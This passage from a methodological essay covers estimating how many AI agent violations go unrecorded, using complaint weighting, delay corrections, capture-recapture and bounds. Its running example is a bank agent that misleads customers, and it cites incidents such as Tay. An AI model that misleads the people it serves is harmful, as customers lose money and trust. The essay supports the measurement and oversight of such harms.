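If some cases are more likely to be recorded than others, and the evaluator knows each case's chance of being recorded, each recorded case can be counted as one divided by that chance. Suppose 40 of the bank's 200 violations involve customers who argue and 160 involve customers who don't. If customers complain about 20% of the violations in the first group and 1.25% in the second, the bank receives eight complaints from the first group and two from the second. Each complaint from the first group counts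 as five violations and each from the second counts as 80, which gives a total of 40 + 160 = 200.

The weights also change the detector's measured sensitivity. If it catches 90% of the violations with arguments and 20% of the quiet ones, its sensitivity on the ten complaints is 76% unweighted and 34% weighted.

This correction is fragile. One more complaint from a quiet customer would add 80 violations to the total, and no weight can account for customers who have no chance of finding out about a violation. The chance of complaining may also depend on something the bank doesn't record, such as whether a customer has a lawyer in the family. According to *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024), modelling is then impossible until the missing information is available.

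### Correcting false-alarm rates

Hidden violations also make a detector's false-alarm rate look too high. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, show how to remove them when their share of the unlabelled cases is known:

true false-alarm rate = (share of unlabelled cases flagged − hidden share × sensitivity) / (1 − hidden share)

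Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity flags 140 of 1,000 unlabelled conversations about expired deadlines, and 10% of the conversations are unrecorded violations. About 90 of the flags are then real violations, and the other 50 are false alarms among 900 harmless conversations. The false-alarm rate is therefore about 5.6%, but it would appear to be 14% if all 1,000 conversations were assumed to be harmless.

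This correction barely changes the false-alarm rate in the bank's ordinary traffic, where violations are 2 per 100,000. It matters most for pools already narrowed down to suspicious cases.

Jain and colleagues also correct for mistaken records. If a quarter of complaints are unfounded, a detector that catches every real violation may flag only 75% of complaints, so the formula raises its score. But the formula assumes that unfounded complaints resemble ordinary harmless conversations. This isn't true at the bank, where customers who complain about a correct answer have usually received one that looks like a violation. A detector that flags 70% of complaints has a corrected sensitivity of about 93% if it almost never flags the unfounded ones, and 87% if it flags a fifth of them.

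The researchers tested their formulas on twelve public datasets and found them effective. But they chose the recorded positives at random, so the tests don't show how the formulas perform on complaints or court cases.

### Correcting for delay

A simple division corrects for reporting delay. If 10% of violations surface within a year, five known cases from the past year imply about 50:

estimated violations = known cases / share that has surfaced by now

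The share has to come from older cases, so each case needs both dates. In the invented record below, nobody finds further cases after the third year.

| Year of event | Known after 1 year | Known after 2 years | Known after 3 years | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 2024 | 8 | 32 | – | 80 |
| 2025 | 5 | – | – | 50 |

The latest counts of known cases are 100 for 2023, 32 for 2024 and 5 for 2025. Only 10% of the 2023 cases were known after one year, and 40% after two. If cases from later years become known at the same rate, the corrected counts are 80 for 2024 (32 / 0.4) and 50 for 2025 (5 / 0.1). The fall from 2023 to 2025 is then 50%, compared with 95% in the uncorrected counts.

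The newest estimate is also the least certain. Given chance variation, five cases are compatible with an average of anywhere from about 1.6 to 11.7, so the total for 2025 could be between 16 and 117 even if the 10% figure is exactly right. A year with no known cases could still have had about 30 violations, because by the rule of three, zero cases are compatible with up to three expected ones.

The method assumes that violations surface as quickly now as they used to. If a newspaper investigation doubles the share found in the first year from 10% to 20%, five cases found that year imply 25 violations instead of 50. An evaluator can look for such changes by comparing how fast cases from different years surfaced, though the newest year always has the least evidence.

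The correction also covers only violations that eventually surface. Customers who never learn that the agent misled them are missing from every row of the table, including the oldest. Even a three-year record would have been too short to capture Rite Aid's use of facial recognition, which became public almost eight years after it began.

### Splitting by date

An evaluator who tunes a detector on some cases has to test it on others. Splitting the cases at random makes the test too easy, because cases involving customers who received the same wrong answer can end up in both sets. It is better to tune on older cases and test on newer ones, keeping all cases from one incident in the same set. This also resembles real use, where a detector runs on events that happen after it was built.

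Splitting by date tends to fill the test set with conspicuous violations, because the newest known violations are the ones people found quickly. A detector may score better on them than it would on all violations from the same months, most of which nobody has found yet. Repeating the test a year later, after more of those violations have been found, would show how much this affected the first score.

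### Contamination

Public cases raise another problem, contamination. Language models train on web text that includes news stories about AI failures. A model trained on coverage of Microsoft's Tay may label Tay's messages correctly because it memorized details of the scandal, which won't help it label a private conversation at a bank.

Whether a model could have memorised a case depends on when the case first became public. If nobody reported a 2024 incident until 2026, it can't be in training data that end in 2025. An evaluator can therefore compare a model's scores on cases published before and after the end of its training data. A score of 90% on the older cases and 70% on the newer ones would suggest that memorisation helped, though the newer cases may be harder. To separate the two explanations, the evaluator can change the names, places and wording in the older cases without changing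 their labels. If the score on the altered cases also falls to about 70%, memorisation is the more likely cause.

A model that can search the web can look up even a case from last week, so the evaluator should turn off web access during the test unless the detector will have it when deployed. Private cases from logs are safest, as long as the company hasn't trained the model on them. Future models may learn the answers in a published reference set, so it is sensible to hold some cases back.

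### Capture-recapture

Comparing two incomplete sources can sometimes help estimate how many cases both missed. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. To count the fish in a lake, for example, they catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second sample. If a fifth of the marked fish turn up in the second sample, that sample probably contains about a fifth of all the fish.

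Suppose the bank has ten confirmed complaints, and a separate log review finds 40 violations. Two violations appear in both. The review thus found two of the ten violations that customers complained about, or 20%. If it found 20% of all violations, the total is 40 / 0.2, or 200:

estimated total = (cases in source A × cases in source B) / cases in both

If five violations appear in both sources, the same formula gives an estimated total of 80. The sources contain 48 different violations in the first case and 45 in the second, so the estimated number found in neither source falls from 152 to 35.

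Such small overlaps make the estimate very imprecise. Two out of ten is compatible with a true share between 2.5% and 56%, so the total could be from about 70 to 1,600. Matching errors matter just as much. If the evaluator misses one of the two shared cases because a customer gave the wrong date, the estimate doubles to 400. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population*, a study of seven Cambodian cities, reports both problems in its own counts.

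### Sources that notice the same cases

The formula assumes that a violation found in one source is no more likely than any other to appear in the second. This is rarely true of AI harms, because conspicuous failures are more likely to draw complaints and to attract reviewers and journalists.

The bank's violations illustrate the effect. As before, 40 involve an argument and 160 don't, and the ten complaints come from eight customers who argued and two who didn't. If the log review finds 60% of the violations with arguments and 10% of the others, it finds 24 + 16 = 40 violations. The expected number found by both sources is (20% × 60% × 40) + (1.25% × 10% × 160) = 5. The estimate is therefore 10 × 40 / 5 = 80, although there are 200 violations.

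The evaluator can't detect the mistake from the numbers 10, 40 and 5. Separate estimates for the two groups would solve the problem if the evaluator could tell the groups apart and had enough cases in each. Here, the expected overlap among the quiet violations is 0.2 cases, so there would usually be no overlap and therefore no estimate for the group that contains most of the violations.

Referrals between sources can distort the estimate even more. If the bank sends all ten complaints to its log reviewers, the review will contain those ten plus the 38 other cases the reviewers found themselves. The formula then gives 10 × 48 / 10, or 48, which wrongly implies that no cases remain hidden. If reviewers instead skip any conversation that already has a complaint, the overlap shrinks towards zero and the estimate becomes far too high.

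### Why a third source may not help

A third source makes it possible to look for dependence between the first two. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of health records, recommends using at least three sources for this reason. Even with a third source, though, it can remain unclear whether the first two are dependent.

Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, used three official lists to estimate how many people in England had a serious drug problem. The lists covered people in treatment, people arrested for possession and people on probation, and together contained 192,551 individuals. Courts and police also refer people to treatment, so the lists depend on one another in several ways. Four statistical models with different assumptions about this dependence all fitted the data perfectly, but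 gave totals of 288,000, 373,000, 404,000 and 927,000.

The usual rules for choosing a model would have selected one with an estimate of 927,000, which experts considered infeasible. Adding a fourth list, of prisoners, raised the best-fitting model's estimate to 1.6 million. The researchers recommend starting from how people move between the lists, because the data can't show which model is right.

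The Agent Incident Registry's creators reject the whole approach for their records. They merged 115 duplicates, but they argue that duplicate reports can't show how many events nobody disclosed or found, because the registry's sources were neither independent nor random samples. A news article, for example, often repeats a security researcher's announcement.

### A test with a known answer

Capture-recapture works better when the sources miss things for different reasons. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested this on the logs of AI agents by replaying recorded sessions while programs that pass on log entries crashed and restarted. A separate ledger kept the true number of actions, which was between 316 and 353 per run.

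Two of the sources were activity logs that lost entries during the same crashes. When the estimates used only those logs, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 10 of 277 runs, and the estimates were too low by 54 actions on average. The third source was the final state of the files and records that the agents had changed. It missed actions that an agent had later undone, but crashes didn't affect it. When the estimates combined the logs with the final state, the interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs.

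That result is somewhat less certain than it looks. Theodoro planned 300 runs but excluded 23, mostly because of timing faults on the laptop that ran them. If all 23 count as failures, the success rate falls from 97% to 90%. The study also covers only one experimental setup, and Theodoro chose its tasks, which influenced how many actions the final state would hide.

Earlier simulations in the same paper show how the method fails without warning. When the logs lost 20% more of the actions that the final state couldn't show, the intervals contained the truth only 19% of the time but were hardly wider than before. Matching also caused errors when Theodoro linked entries by an action's effect instead of an exact identifier, because different actions with the same effect looked like overlap. In one of the two test environments, this lowered the success rate from about 95% to 40%.

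For the bank, complaints to a regulator and complaints to the company would be a poor pair of sources because both depend on a customer noticing the error. It would be better to pair complaints with a random audit of abandoned payment disputes. The audit could find customers who gave up without complaining, though it would miss those who never opened a dispute.

### Bounds instead of a single number

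When the evaluator can't defend one estimate, a range based on stated assumptions is more honest. The case in which complaints and the log review share five violations shows how. The two sources contain 45 different violations, five found only through complaints and 35 found only by the review. The evaluator can express dependence as an odds ratio, the odds that the review found a violation with a complaint divided by the odds that it found one without. The total is then:

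estimated total = 45 + odds ratio × (5 × 35 / 5) = 45 + 35 × odds ratio

An odds ratio of 1 means that the sources are independent and gives the earlier estimate of 80. If conspicuous cases attract both complaints and reviewers, the ratio is above 1. Each row of the table rests on a stronger assumption than the one above it.

| Assumption | Violations a year |
|---|---|
| All 45 confirmed cases are genuine | 45 or more |
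| A random review of 10,000 conversations also found none and missed none | 45 to about 3,000 |
| The odds ratio is between 1 and 5 | 80 to 220 |
| The sources are independent | 80 |

The true number, 200, falls inside the first three ranges but outside the last row's, which is the most precise. An evaluator who had capped the odds ratio at 3 would have reported 80 to 150 and also missed the true number, since the actual ratio is about 4.4. These figures leave out chance, which would widen the third range considerably because there are only five shared cases.

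Theodoro tried this kind of range on the agent logs. When the range allowed for an odds ratio of up to 1.5, it contained the true number in 271 of 277 runs, compared with 250 when the calculation assumed independence. Theodoro chose the limits after seeing the results, so another evaluator can't simply adopt 1.5.

Bounds can also show how much unrecorded cases could change an estimate. Suppose 30 of the 45 known violations, or 67%, cost the customer money. If another 155 violations remain hidden, the true share could be as low as 15% (if none of those did) or as high as 93% (if all did). With only 35 hidden, the range narrows to between 38% and 81%. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, recommend such bounds for research on incident databases, where the range widens as the share of unreported incidents grows.

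Doubtful labels can be handled the same way. In the Agent Incident Registry, 33% of the 380 cases in which an agent acted involved realised harm, but in some records it was debatable whether the agent, a person or an attacker had acted. Dropping the debatable records gives 32%. Reassigning them to make the result as low or as high as possible gives a range of 27% to 42%. This range reflects only the doubt about who acted, and doesn't account for incidents missing from the registry.

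### A reporting checklist

Anyone who publishes a reference set, or a result based on one, should state:

- **The question.** Define the event, the unit, the exposure and the period, and give the rules for borderline cases.
- **The evidence for each label.** Record the source and whether it contains an allegation, an admission, a formal finding or a transcript that someone has checked.
- **The coding.** Say how many people or models labelled the cases, whether they saw each other's answers, and how well they agreed before discussion.
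- **The unknowns.** Count them separately from harmless cases, and explain what happened to them in each calculation.
- **The dates.** Give the date of the event, the date of discovery and the date of the last search.
- **The merging rules.** Explain when two reports count as one case, and which sources pass cases to one another.
- **Possible contamination.** List which cases were public before the end of each model's training data, and whether the model could search the web.
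- **The corrections.** Print the raw counts beside the corrected ones, along with the assumed chance of recording and the evidence for it. This applies equally to the Rogan-Gladen correction for detector errors and to any reweighting towards real use.
- **The range.** Show how far the result moves under other plausible assumptions, especially if conspicuous cases are likelier to reach every source.
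- **The intended use.** Name which of the four uses the set suits, and warn against the others.
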